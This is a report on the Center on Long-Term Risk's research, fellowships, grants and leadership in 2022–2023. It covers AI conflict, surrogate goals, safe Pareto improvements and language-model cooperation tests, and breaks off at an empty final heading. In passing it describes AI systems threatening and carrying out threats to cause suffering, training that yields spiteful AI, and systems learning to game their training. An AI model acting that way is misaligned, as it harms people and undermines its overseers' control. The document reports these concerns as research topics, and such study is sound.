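# The Center on Long-Term Risk in 2022 and 2023: research, fellowships and funding after FTX

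## What was the Center on Long-Term Risk at the start of 2022?

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a small research charity in London. Its staff study how advanced artificial intelligence could cause suffering on an enormous scale and how to make that less likely. It has loose ties to effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. In December 2021 it had the equivalent of about fourteen full-time staff. They also ran fellowships for newcomers to the field and advised on grants to outside researchers.

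### What CLR means by an s-risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) wants to reduce "s-risks", short for risks of astronomical suffering. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) defines them as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. For example, an AI system might threaten to create vast numbers of suffering minds unless a rival gives way, and then carry out the threat.

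The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) added the comparison with expected suffering to its definition of an s-risk after a reader complained. When CLR posted the preface to its research agenda on the forum LessWrong in December 2019, it defined an s-risk as any event that would cause far more suffering than Earth has ever seen. The reader pointed out that this seemed to cover a future in which humanity settled a great many planets, each with about as much suffering as Earth has today. Under the current wording, such a future counts only if its suffering is large compared with what one should expect anyway. CLR also excludes suffering that nobody can influence from the comparison. The new wording is closer to what CLR worries about, but it is harder to apply because nobody has a good estimate of expected future suffering.

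DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, CLR's later introduction to the subject, sorts s-risks by origin. Incidental s-risks would be side effects of large projects, natural ones would come about without anyone's involvement, and agential ones would come from powerful beings who intend harm. Threats are agential, and CLR spends most of its effort there.

### Why AI, and why conflict between AI systems

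*Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, pointed to space colonisation, by humans or misaligned AI, as a major route to suffering on this scale. The 2022 review emphasises permanence, describing futures in which a large fraction of sentient beings can no longer escape from misery. It says that CLR's staff "currently believe" such lock-in would most likely involve transformative AI, but gives no argument for this belief. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), the research agenda that still guided CLR in 2022, uses "transformative" for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

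The case for working on conflict in particular is more developed. According to the agenda's preface, s-risks might arise from malevolence, by accident or in the course of conflict, and threats against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. An AI system seeking a concession from somebody who cares about suffering has a reason to threaten to cause it, while a system indifferent to people has no special reason to make them suffer. A reviewer of the agenda in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, found few plausible paths to the worst s-risks and considered carried-out threats the most plausible. But the reviewer would recommend the agenda mainly to people who think s-risks far outweigh human extinction, and expected that anyone else would do more good through other technical safety work.

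CLR uses "AI conflict" to mean destructive bargaining failure between powerful AI systems, such as war or a threat that one of them carries out. It is not obvious why very capable systems would ever let this happen, because fighting wastes resources that they could have divided. Clifton illustrates this with an example from the political scientist Robert Powell. Two countries dispute a territory worth *d* to each. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and each side would lose resources worth *c* by fighting. If they fight, the first can expect *pd* − *c* and the second (1 − *p*)*d* − *c*. Now suppose they both trust a war simulator that gives the first country victory with the same probability *p*, and they let one run of it decide who gets the territory. The first can then expect *pd* and the second (1 − *p*)*d*, so each is better off by *c*.

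Rational parties should therefore prefer the simulator, so a war between them needs explaining. Clifton finds two explanations most plausible. The parties may be unable to commit credibly to a settlement, or each may have private information about its own strength and a reason to misstate it. Advanced AI could ease both problems, for instance if systems could inspect each other's code. It could also make things worse, because a system that can bind itself to keep promises can also use that ability to make binding threats. Each side may then rush to commit first (a "commitment race").

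*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) sets out two conditions that must hold for such work to add to ordinary alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their overseers want. AI systems must sometimes fail to avoid costly conflict, and alignment must be either insufficient or unnecessary for preventing it.

Their examples of how alignment is insufficient all involve systems that are trying to obey. Overseers might lock in a design that cannot solve commitment and information problems. AI systems might unintentionally corrupt the preferences of the people they serve, or a catastrophe might leave the overseers unable to correct a system that has misunderstood them. To explain why alignment is unnecessary, the three suggest that coarse changes to training data could make even a misaligned system less spiteful,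 provided the changes take effect before it learns to game its training. A future with a misaligned AI could still be much less bad if the AI were not spiteful.

The argument is openly conditional. Its authors assume, but do not try to show, that the expected losses from AI conflict are high enough to be worth studying. They expect the real disagreements to be about how likely the various conflicts are, how bad they would be, and how much conflict research would help compared with more work on alignment.

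### From a Swiss student group to a UK charity

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) says it began in 2011 as a student group in Switzerland. Its *Transparency* page dates its founding to July 2013, when it became the Foundational Research Institute, with volunteers and no expenses. It spent $28,422 in 2014. Brian Tomasik, who had been writing essays on reducing suffering since 2006, did much of the early thinking. The group coined the term "s-risk" in 2016.

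The institute belonged to a larger Swiss body, the Effective Altruism Foundation, which also worked on global health, farm animal welfare and fundraising. In 2019 the foundation narrowed its focus to s-risks from AI. It moved its headquarters from Berlin to London, with a team of six, and that December it began to publish the agenda by Jesse Clifton, a newly hired statistician who would later lead CLR's conflict research. The foundation's other work ended more gradually than CLR described in its 2022 review. There, CLR wrote that all projects other than s-risk research stopped in 2019, though it warned that its short history was "stylized/simplified". In its plans for 2020, the foundation still meant to keep raising money from professional poker players, and it was looking for someone to take over a service that passed on tax-deductible donations.

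The group took its present name in March 2020. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained that the old name had sounded grandiose for such a small group, and that "institute" is a protected term in the UK. It left the word "suffering" out of the new name because academics tended to associate it with direct charity and activism. CLR was legally a project of the Swiss foundation until the end of 2021, when a new UK charity, registered on 7 July that year, took over its operations. At the start of 2022, the research group was more than eight years old, but the charity running it had barely begun to operate.

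### Research programmes and plans for 2022

The 2022 review lists three research programmes. Most of the effort went to AI conflict. Another programme, s-risk macrostrategy, is a broad search for causes and considerations that CLR may have overlooked, including reasons to work on something other than AI conflict.

The remaining programme, Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds (ECL), starts from the possibility that somewhere in the universe, too far away to contact, there are agents who reason much as people here do but value different things. If people here act partly for the sake of those agents' values, that is evidence that the distant agents, reasoning in a similar way, act partly for the sake of human values. Because the two groups cannot communicate, the argument rests entirely on the similarity of their reasoning.

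If the argument works, it may imply that everyone should maximise an impartial weighted sum of the values of agents across the universe, largely regardless of their own values. CLR notes that many decision theories support the argument, but that causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about, mostly does not. ECL is also relevant to the conflict programme, because an aligned AI that served only its makers' values and cooperated badly with agents who held other values would do poorly by the weighted sum.

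CLR's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* describes what the organisation intended to do with these programmes. It begins with staff's assessment that their models of conflict had improved, but that their best candidate interventions were still either indirect, such as doing more research, or not robust enough to put into practice.

The conflict group planned to write up what CLR knew about agential s-risks more rigorously, partly so that outside researchers could criticise the work. It would also continue its technical research on Cooperative AI, the field that studies how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. Its questions included how much mutual transparency helps when agents lack information about each other, how AI systems might develop preferences that lead to conflict, and what large language models could be used to study. The group also meant to develop and evaluate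 possible interventions such as surrogate goals, which are harmless extra goals meant to draw threats away from what people value.

Two other lead researchers planned to work on ECL. One would study whether it should change which causes people prioritise, and the other would study whether future agents would practise it by default. The second also planned to continue forecasting AI progress.

Outside research, CLR planned to hire permanent researchers, run an introductory fellowship and a summer research fellowship, make grants through its CLR Fund and keep advising a large funder. It was also considering regular retreats, and more public outreach after it had revisited its communication strategy. The operations team had to finish the transfer from Switzerland, build procedures for a new leadership structure and find a long-term arrangement for running the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity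 that CLR staff had helped set up. CLR budgeted 236,000 Swiss francs a month for all this and estimated that its assets would last 8.8 months.

### Caution about publicity

CLR leaves much of its research unpublished because it sees "raising the salience of s-risks as potentially harmful". In a footnote to its 2022 review, it accepts that this makes an informative public review difficult, which makes these plans harder to compare with results. The footnote does not explain what the harm would be.

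In 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation wrote guidelines on how to discuss the long-term future, in consultation with Nick Beckstead of the Open Philanthropy Project, a large US grantmaker. In companion guidelines, Beckstead asked other groups to give more room to the concerns of people focused on suffering. The foundation summarised its own guidelines as advising writers to treat pessimistic views of the future with nuance, stress moral uncertainty and cooperation, and anticipate misreadings. It felt responsible for ensuring that people who came to prioritise s-risks through its writing also shared its commitment against violence. It also expected the guidelines to make major funders more interested in s-risks, and mentioned a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy in that context.

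Simon Knutsson, a philosopher who had worked on s-risks at the Foundational Research Institute, objected strongly, treating the grant and the two sets of guidelines as a leading example of "censoring research and suppressing ideas and debates". The foundation agrees with him that the money and guidelines were connected, but not about whether the connection was benign. It admitted that it should have sought more feedback and published the full text sooner. CLR later extended its commitment to the guidelines until at least the end of 2022.

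Guidelines about tone do not by themselves prevent publication, and caution is only one reason why CLR's work stays unpublished. The 2022 review says that the conflict group had not shared a significant majority of that year's research with its intended audiences, and attributes much of this to unfinished work. It adds that other researchers had accumulated ideas without writing them up. In December 2023, Clifton wrote that most of the work on commitment races was non-public and acknowledged "a lot of research debt". So when no paper exists on a topic, an outsider cannot tell whether CLR is withholding a result, has a backlog, or found nothing. The published work shows the minimum that CLR achieved. CLR's claims of "significant progress" are its own staff's judgements, and in 2021 it had no systematic outside evaluation to compare them with.

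### The sources and their limits

Two year-end posts on the Effective Altruism Forum contain most of what is publicly known about CLR in 2022 and 2023. The December 2022 post is the Forum version of the annual review, and Clifton wrote the December 2023 post. Both are good evidence of what CLR was trying to do, what it published and who took part in its programmes. They are also appeals for donations, so the failures they report, such as slow community growth and results that nobody had written up, deserve more trust than the praise.

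The audited accounts are more reliable, but only about money. The auditors' opinion in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* for its first period covers the financial statements. The auditors read the trustees' description of the research only for material inconsistencies and did not assess its quality. The charity's spending also excludes nine grants, worth $304,350 in total, that the Swiss foundation made on CLR's recommendation in this period.

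These first accounts cover almost eighteen months, from 7 July 2021, when the charity was registered, to 31 December 2022. CLR's operations moved over only at the end of 2021, so most of the activity presumably falls in 2022, but the totals are not calendar-year figures. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2023) covers twelve months, so comparing the two sets directly would be misleading. CLR's published budgets follow calendar years, but they give planned spending, which can differ considerably from actual spending. The accounts are in pounds, the fundraising targets in dollars, and the budgets up to 2021 in Swiss francs.

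## What did its researchers work on, and what did they find?

### When early work on conflict could matter

In September 2022 Jesse Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni published *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a sequence of three posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. It addresses the objection that AI systems clever enough to wage a costly war should also be able to settle instead, so nobody needs to work on preventing conflict in advance.

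The three see two ways in which this could be wrong. The systems might not see conflict as bad for them, since a system that wants its rival to suffer may prefer a fight to any settlement the rival would accept. Or they might become able to fight before they can make peace. Systems that could exchange proofs and binding promises could settle some disputes caused by private information or an inability to commit. But adopting such technology may be too risky in the early competition between advanced AI systems, and proving things about complex programs faces basic computational obstacles. Proofs and promises alone also would not address the remaining causes of conflict. Two parties may each commit to a demand believing that the other will yield (miscoordination), and some systems may want conflict.

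Successful alignment would remove some of these causes, so the sequence concentrates on "unendorsed" conflict, which a system's overseer would have rejected on reflection at the time of deployment. An aligned system would start such a conflict only if it bargained badly or misunderstood what its overseer wanted, and if consulting the overseer also failed to prevent the conflict. These conditions are hard to meet together, because a system that is trying to obey should check before it does anything irreversible.

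Another objection is that aligned AI assistants, if they arrive, could probably do this research much faster than people can now. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni accept much of this and advise researchers to leave questions that can wait to the assistants. But they still see a case for writing advice early to keep aligned systems from locking in bad bargaining commitments. CLR planned to collect such advice in an "overseer's manual". The three also recommend studying how training produces conflict-seeking preferences, because that knowledge might help even if alignment fails.

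### Disclosing secrets on conditions

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023) is a study of conflicts that start because of private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton presented it at AAAI, a large AI conference. CLR's 2022 review lists the paper under an earlier title, with "revelation" in place of "disclosure".

Their main example is a dispute over territory. Country 1 offers Country 2 a share, and they fight if Country 2 refuses. Country 1 does not know whether Country 2's army is weak or strong. Country 2 could let inspectors verify its strength, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Without that knowledge, Country 1 will not risk a sneak attack, because a wrong guess would hurt it more than a right one would help. So a strong Country 2 keeps the inspectors out. If Country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it offers less than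 a strong Country 2 will accept, and the two go to war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton then suppose each party can submit a device, such as a computer program, that reads the other's device before deciding what to disclose and what to do. Country 2's device could admit the inspectors only if Country 1's device is bound not to exploit the weak point. If one party submits a different device, the others punish it and keep their secrets from it.

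The central result is a "folk theorem", which describes all the payoffs that players can reach in equilibrium. They can reach any feasible outcome that gives each player, whatever its private information, at least what it could expect to get while the others punished it. They can therefore reach efficient outcomes, in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. In an earlier theorem by the economist Françoise Forges, players could not disclose verifiable information, so an outcome also had to ensure that nobody could gain by lying. In some classic bargaining problems, no efficient outcome meets that requirement.

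The theorem needs strong assumptions. Players must be able to read each other's devices and observe a shared random signal. They must also start with the same probabilities and be unable to disclose anything false. The basic device also cooperates only with the exact devices it is built to recognise. DiGiovanni and Clifton relaxed this restriction by writing a program that cooperates with any program that discloses and cooperates in return, apart from rare failures. Two such programs could go on simulating each other forever, so each cooperates unconditionally with a small probability *ε*. A player who cheats can exploit this, but gains at most *u*((1 − *ε*)⁻² − 1), where *u* is the largest payoff in the game. With *ε* at 1 per cent, that is about 2 per cent of *u*.

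DiGiovanni and Clifton accept that no present institution or AI system is this transparent, and that separately trained neural networks may not understand each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly objects that revealing source code "may be impractical". *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites the result more favourably, as a way to sustain efficient outcomes when information is incomplete. The theorem shows that peace is possible among agents this transparent but doesn't guarantee it, because there may be many efficient outcomes and the parties can still fight over which to choose.

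### Commitment races and surrogate goals

That choice drives a commitment race, in which parties hurry to bind themselves first and may end up with demands that cannot all be met. Clifton wrote in December 2023 that many researchers thought such races could be an important cause of AI conflict, but that there had been no precise account of how they work. CLR had spent part of the year looking for one and believed it had made significant progress.

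Surrogate goals could make the consequences milder when parties make incompatible demands, though they do not prevent such demands. An agent adopts an extra goal that its principals do not otherwise care about, and responds to threats against that goal as it would to threats against what they value. A rival then has no reason to prefer threatening what the principals value.

In an invented example, B demands 4 units from A and threatens harm that would make A lose 10 units and B lose 1. A refuses 20 per cent of the time, and B then always carries out the threat. Now suppose that A adopts a surrogate goal, and B aims the same threat at this harmless stand-in. B would still lose 1 unit by carrying it out.

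| | Threat against what A values | Threat against the stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| A's expected loss | 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2 | 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2 |
| B's expected gain | 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 3.0 | 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 3.0 |

A is better off by 2 and B loses nothing. But B must believe that A will take the new threat as seriously as the original one. Otherwise B will make the original threat, and A's expected loss will be 5.2 again. A must also concede neither more nor less often than before. If A gave in 90 per cent of the time, its loss would rise to 3.6 and B's gain to 3.5, so B would have more reason to make threats. If A gave in only 60 per cent of the time, B would gain just 2.0 and would do better to return to the original threat.

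In the review, Clifton adds that surrogate goals must be "counterfactual", meaning that AI systems would not adopt them by default. Otherwise, CLR's work would change nothing. CLR and two outside researchers, Nathaniel Sauerberg and Caspar Oesterheld, looked for ways to make surrogate goals credible and counterfactual, such as monitoring computing power. In another project, CLR researchers worked with Oesterheld and Filip Sondej to implement surrogate goals in existing language models.

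### Would confident bargainers accept a safe Pareto improvement?

A surrogate goal that works as in the example is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), because neither side does worse than before, whatever A's rate of refusal, as long as that rate stays the same. Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, who proposed SPIs, considered principals who cannot put probabilities on how their agents will bargain. A party with definite expectations may be less willing to accept an SPI. It might expect its rival to give way, and fear that any sign of flexibility would weaken its own bargaining position.

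DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé took up this problem in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), which CLR had in draft by the end of 2023. They imagine two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants do not agree, both principals get nothing. Each assistant may insist on its principal's favourite slot because it expects the other to yield, and then no meeting takes place.

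The proposed remedy is a program that can renegotiate. It has a tough default strategy but first works out what the two programs' defaults would produce together. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise, they use their defaults. A player certain that nobody will punish its willingness to renegotiate cannot expect to lose by using such a program.

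The two sides still have to agree on which improvement to make. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program, and a fixed rule chooses from the overlap. Under a similar assumption about punishment, players are willing to use programs that guarantee each of them at least the worst payoff they could get in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, each player is guaranteed at least 1 instead of nothing. In the invented example, if the same assumptions held, A would lose at most the 4 units that B demands, instead of the full 10.

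The guarantee sets only a minimum, so the assistants may stop at the third slot even though tossing a coin between the first two would give each principal 2 on average. Players must also be certain that the other side will not punish flexibility, and DiGiovanni and colleagues leave open which realistic conditions would violate this assumption. They also assume that both sides know all the payoffs and can read each other's code. The paper gives self-interested bargainers a reason to accept a limit on their losses, but in a setting far from any existing AI system. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) has since approached SPIs through commitments that others can verify after the fact.

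### Spiteful AI

SPIs offer little protection against an AI that wants others to suffer, because hitting a harmless stand-in would not satisfy it. The 2022 sequence describes how training could produce such an AI. If overseers train several systems together to guard vaults and repeatedly select the highest scorer, a system can succeed by lowering its rivals' scores as well as by raising its own. It may then come to want to harm its rivals as an end in itself. Overseers can foresee this without knowing what else the system will want, and can remove the incentive by not rewarding systems for beating each other.

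Nicolas Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton returned to the subject in a 2023 post, *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*. Clifton presented this line of work mainly as a safeguard in case alignment does not fully succeed. The danger depends on whether spite towards particular rivals in training turns into spite towards anyone, which the sequence describes as plausible but does not show. To find out, researchers would need to measure spite in real models and see how different kinds of training affect it.

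### Testing language models

CLR began to build tools for such measurements in 2022, starting with what it called the first Cooperative AI dataset for evaluating large language models. It also worked on generating test cases automatically. This work probably led to *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, which Alan Chan, Maxime Riché and Clifton posted in March 2023. That year, CLR researchers also ran exploratory tests of GPT-4 and Claude, looking for behaviour that deserved closer study.

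Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) thought existing tests of cooperation in language models used settings that were too simple, such as splitting a sum of money. In *Welfare Diplomacy*, they adapted the board game Diplomacy, in which seven European powers negotiate, move armies and fleets, and compete for 34 supply centres. In the ordinary game, the first player to capture 18 centres wins, so the players cannot all cooperate for long. Welfare Diplomacy has no winner and ends after a fixed number of years. Each winter, players receive one point for every centre they hold beyond their number of military units, and they try to collect as many points as they can. Disarming therefore earns points, but it also makes a player easier to attack. For a simplified board with at least six players, the paper proves that everyone disarming early can be a stable equilibrium, because the other players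 can jointly punish anyone who rearms.

Mukobi and colleagues tested six models: GPT-4, the base version of GPT-4 without chat training, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Claude Instant 1.2 and Llama 2 70B. In each game, one model played all seven countries for ten years, with three rounds of messages per turn. Most games used more than three million tokens of text, which made them expensive, so the researchers ran only five per condition. The main score was Nash welfare, which multiplies the players' average yearly points together and so is low if any player does badly.

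GPT-4 scored highest and Claude Instant 1.2 lowest. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did better than players who moved at random, but many of the other models did not. This result is weaker than the claim in the paper's introduction that most of the agents "attain high welfare". However, players took far fewer centres from each other than in ordinary Diplomacy, and welfare tended to rise with more rounds of messages.

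Mukobi and colleagues also replaced one or two players with exploiters. These played like GPT-4 until the other players had ten or fewer units in total or three years had passed. They then switched to a program trained to win ordinary Diplomacy, and disarmed again near the end to collect points. Even a single exploiter could profit at the others' expense. The language models failed to defend themselves and kept attributing peaceful motives to the exploiters long after the attacks had begun. Each set of exploiters played only one game, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

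This may be the more important finding for CLR, because the models cooperated only as long as nobody took advantage of it. But all six models are long out of date, and it is unclear how well behaviour in Diplomacy predicts behaviour elsewhere, so the game and the exploitation test are more useful today than the scores.

### Distant cooperation, aliens and the timing of spending

Work outside the conflict group was more varied. Emery Cooper studied what ECL, the argument for cooperating with distant agents who reason similarly, implies for choosing causes and designing AI. Daniel Kokotajlo built a model of ECL and identified the main questions on which its practical importance depends. Tristan Cook published two models. One extends the "grabby aliens" model of civilisations that expand rapidly through space to estimate how likely Earth's descendants are to meet others. If a meeting is likely,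 conflict with alien AI becomes a concern too. Cook built the other with Guillaume Corlouer to find the best schedule of spending on AI safety, and they concluded that funders should probably be spending more now.

### Reception and later plans

Cook's aliens work drew considerable discussion online, and S. Jay Olson, who studies extraterrestrial civilisations, called it "fascinating and complete". The conflict research had fewer readers. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) admitted that its 2022 sequence "didn't get much engagement", although some outside researchers had liked the drafts. On the Alignment Forum, the three posts of *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* have scores of 16, 11 and 10 and no comments. CLR did not share most of its other conflict research that year, and its "research debt" grew in 2023. Peer reviewers accepted the papers on commitment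 games and SPIs, which is good evidence that the mathematics is sound and new, but not that AI developers could use it.

Three people commented on the quality of CLR's research in testimonials in the 2022 review. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety organisation, was glad that somebody was doing CLR's job. He had seen it "occasionally make small amounts of legible-to-me progress", but thought it also spent effort on "obvious dead-ends", which he did not name. Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, considered CLR's focus areas the most important ones for reducing future suffering and had learnt a lot from its research. Kokotajlo wrote that the best thinking about s-risks and AI cooperation happened at CLR, but he had been one of its lead researchers until that summer. CLR collected all three statements for a fundraising appeal,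 so they are not a representative sample of outside opinion, though Soares's criticism counts for more because CLR had no financial reason to print it.

For the first half of 2024, CLR's priority was to turn its internal results into work that others could use. Clifton thought the group was ready to draft basic recommendations for the overseer's manual, on how to implement SPIs and how to leave difficult bargaining decisions to wiser successors. CLR also planned to write an agenda for empirical research on language models in the first quarter and hire people to carry it out. In its annual report for 2023, which a trustee signed in October 2024, CLR listed both projects as plans for 2024 and mentioned no finished version of either. This does not show that CLR had abandoned them, since the report covers the previous year. The SPI paper was published at a conference on multi-agent systems in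 May 2025. It still leaves open how the theory could inform the design of real AI systems.

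## Who worked there, who led it, and how did the fellowships run?

### Leaders and researchers in 2022

CLR had no chief executive in 2022. Its lead researchers ran it together with a Director of Operations, Stefan Torges, who also led community building. Jesse Clifton headed the largest team, the Causes of Conflict group, whose other members were Anni Leskelä, Anthony DiGiovanni, Julian Stastny, Maxime Riché, Mia Taylor and Nicolas Macé. Emery Cooper and Daniel Kokotajlo led smaller projects, and Tristan Cook worked on models of AI strategy. A board of five unpaid trustees chose the leadership and advised on strategy but left daily decisions to the managers.

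Kokotajlo left for OpenAI that year, but sources give different dates. CLR's 2022 review says "early in the year" in its main text and "mid-2022" in a footnote, while its first accounts list his management role as ending in April. He may have given up management before he left, which would explain some of the difference. He left because he mostly did AI forecasting, which he thought would be easier inside an AI lab. He continued to mentor CLR's summer fellows and planned a research retreat on ECL for early 2023.

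The operations team was short-handed too. One member left in the summer of 2022, and CLR didn't find a replacement until near the end of the year. It kept payroll and accounting running as usual, but had to postpone improvements to IT security and a full review of its policies.

### A single director from August 2023

Amrit Sidhu-Brar became Director of Operations in March 2023. Torges left that role in June and joined the board at the start of July, just as its chair, Ruairi Donnelly, resigned. In August Clifton became sole Executive Director, and Cooper stopped being a lead researcher. These dates come from the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2023 accounts, which list both Sidhu-Brar and Torges as Director of Operations for about three months. Clifton's review instead describes a handover after Torges left. Clifton announced the new structure there but didn't explain why CLR wanted it.

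Clifton also reports that three staff members left in 2023 and two joined. In the accounts, average staff, counting part-timers pro rata, rose from 9 in the first accounting period to 12.7 in 2023, but much of this apparent growth could come from when staff joined the new charity's payroll. If fourteen people were on the payroll for only the last twelve months of the eighteen-month first period, the average would be a little over nine. CLR does not explain in the accounts how it calculated the average. In its first accounts, it gave the average for the same period as 15 because it counted each part-timer as one person.

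Neither of the 2023 appointments lasted long. Harry Day replaced Sidhu-Brar in June 2024, and Clifton stepped down in January 2025. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, Clifton (2025) wrote that he stepped down because he had lost confidence in the work. Arguments about "cluelessness" had persuaded him that nobody can tell whether attempts to reduce s-risks decrease or increase expected total suffering. DiGiovanni, Leskelä and Macé had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. Cook became Managing Director and Taylor became Interim Research Director. Both had first come to CLR as summer fellows.

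### How the Summer Research Fellowship worked

Summer Research Fellows join CLR's team for about two months to work on a project of their own. They agree on the project with a mentor, who meets them weekly, and occasionally present their progress to the team. Fellows range from undergraduates testing whether research suits them to experienced researchers who may not prioritize s-risks themselves. For many of them, CLR expects learning to matter more than immediate research output.

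In *Apply to CLR as a researcher or summer research fellow!*, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) offered five to ten nine-week fellowships for 2022, at £4,000 a month in London. It required no formal qualifications. Applicants first spent two to three hours on a form. Those who got through then spent up to twelve hours on a two-page research proposal and two shorter sketches, for which CLR paid them £400. The last stage was a video interview.

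The 2023 round was similar but less generous. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Research Fellowship 2023* (2023) offered three to ten places for eight weeks. CLR could promise only between £1,800 and £4,000 a month because it did not yet know what it could afford. Payment for the proposal stage fell to £250. The earlier call had described CLR as "well-funded and well-networked", but the new one dropped "well-funded". Applicants could choose among six mentors, three of whom did not work at CLR: Kokotajlo, Caspar Oesterheld and Abram Demski, who studies decision theory and the foundations of agency. Selection depended heavily on whether a mentor was interested in supervising the proposal.

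The uncertain pay did not put people off. CLR's calls for applicants, including the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Research Fellowship 2025* (2025), give these figures for the first five rounds:

| Round | Applications | Offers | Offers per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 67 | 11 | 16 |
| 2021 | 79 | 13 | 16 |
| 2022 | 81 | 10 | 12 |
| 2023 | 174 | 13 | 7 |
| 2024 | 219 | 10 | 5 |

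Applications more than doubled between 2022 and 2023, while the number of fellows rose only from nine to ten. When a reader of the 2023 review asked whether a shortage of talent was still the main bottleneck, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) replied that talent and funding were both important constraints. CLR clearly had no shortage of applicants, but many of them may have been unsuitable, so the number of applications does not show whether talent was the main bottleneck.

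Fellows in 2022 gave an average of 4.8 out of 5 when CLR asked whether they were glad to have taken part, and 9.5 out of 10 when it asked whether they would recommend the programme to a friend with a similar background. All ten fellows who answered the first question in 2021 had given full marks, but that survey was not anonymous, and several respondents were working for CLR, on trial there or living on its grants. The 2022 review does not state how many of the nine fellows replied. Clifton's 2023 review gives no ratings, and neither it nor the 2023 accounts name that year's ten fellows or describe their projects, so it is hard to judge whether the larger pool of applicants led to better work.

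### What the 2022 fellows did next

Among the nine fellows of 2022, Mia Taylor joined CLR's conflict group and later led its empirical research, and Hjalmar Wijk went to the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation in California. Another fellow, David Udell, went on to work on shard theory, an account of how training forms the values of people and AI systems. Sylvester Kollin published two posts on decision theory in connection with the fellowship, and in 2023 wrote another with Macé and Clifton.

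Other fellows kept working with CLR from outside. Alan Chan co-wrote both papers on cooperation in language models, and Nathaniel Sauerberg helped with the research on surrogate goals. James Faville announced a new introductory course for CLR in 2024. The review also lists Nisan Stiennon and Quratul Zainab as fellows, but does not record what they did afterwards.

CLR calls the fellowship a "springboard" for junior researchers who went on to other organisations, but adds in a footnote that it had "not systematically assessed" how much difference the fellowship made to their careers. This is a serious gap, because a programme that accepts one applicant in eight will tend to pick people who would have found good jobs anyway. One former fellow, Michael Aird, who took part in 2020 and later became a research manager at the think tank Rethink Priorities, said he drew on CLR's example when helping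 to design a research fellowship there.

There is much better evidence that CLR used the fellowship to recruit its own staff. In 2021, 64 people applied for a permanent research post. By February 2022, CLR had made one offer and was considering two more, all to people who had completed the summer programme. According to CLR's *Summer Research Fellowship*, a general description of the programme, most researchers hired over the past four years were former fellows. The summer works partly as a long job trial, in which CLR and the fellow can find out whether they want to continue.

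### Introductory courses, a retreat and calls

The S-risk Intro Fellowship was a much smaller commitment, an online series of workshops on CLR's thinking with no research project. CLR ran two groups of seven in February and March 2022. Participants rated their overall satisfaction at 8 out of 10, and gave the fellowship 7.7 when asked to compare it with an ideal introductory fellowship. A year later the course had 24 participants.

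In October 2022, 33 people attended an S-risk Retreat. CLR asked them how valuable it was compared with what they would otherwise have been doing, and the average answer (a geometric mean) was 8.1 times as valuable. Attendees may not be good judges of this just after spending several days with friends and colleagues. On average, they put the chance that they would want to attend a similar event the next year at about 76 per cent, which seems a more modest endorsement. CLR planned another retreat for 2023 if it could afford one, but there is no mention of one in Clifton's review or the accounts for that year.

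CLR's staff also held over 150 individual calls and meetings in 2022 with people who might contribute to its mission, and invited some of them to the office. Staff thought perhaps five to ten of these people could become really valuable members of the community. Calls continued in 2023, though CLR did not publish a number.

### Grants from the CLR Fund

CLR also supported people outside its own programmes through the CLR Fund. A board-appointed committee that included two trustees assessed the applications.

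The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2022 review lists ten grants. Three paid for study or career planning, including a top-up to Johannes Treutlein's scholarship for a master's degree in Toronto. The other seven supported research. Samuel Martin received a six-month extension to study whether work on AI conflict duplicates work on alignment, the question that he, Clifton and DiGiovanni addressed in their 2022 sequence. Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea received a year's funding to research the possibility that advanced AI will arrive soon. Gary O'Brien received funding so that he could study wild animal suffering instead of teaching in the last year of his PhD, and Asher Soryl worked on the ethics of spreading life to other planets.

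The Center on Long-Term Risk's accounts, which cover a longer period, show only the Swiss foundation's nine grants, which totaled $304,350 and averaged about $34,000. The charity separately awarded one person a £4,878 scholarship, which might be the missing tenth grant, but this isn't stated in either document.

The sums were smaller in 2023. The fund made three grants totalling £31,533, and the Swiss foundation made four more on its advice, totalling £63,900. Together they came to roughly $120,000 at the exchange rates of the time. One grant paid for an academic's time to research Cooperative AI, and another paid for an independent researcher to travel to London to work with others in the field.

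### Why the community grew slowly

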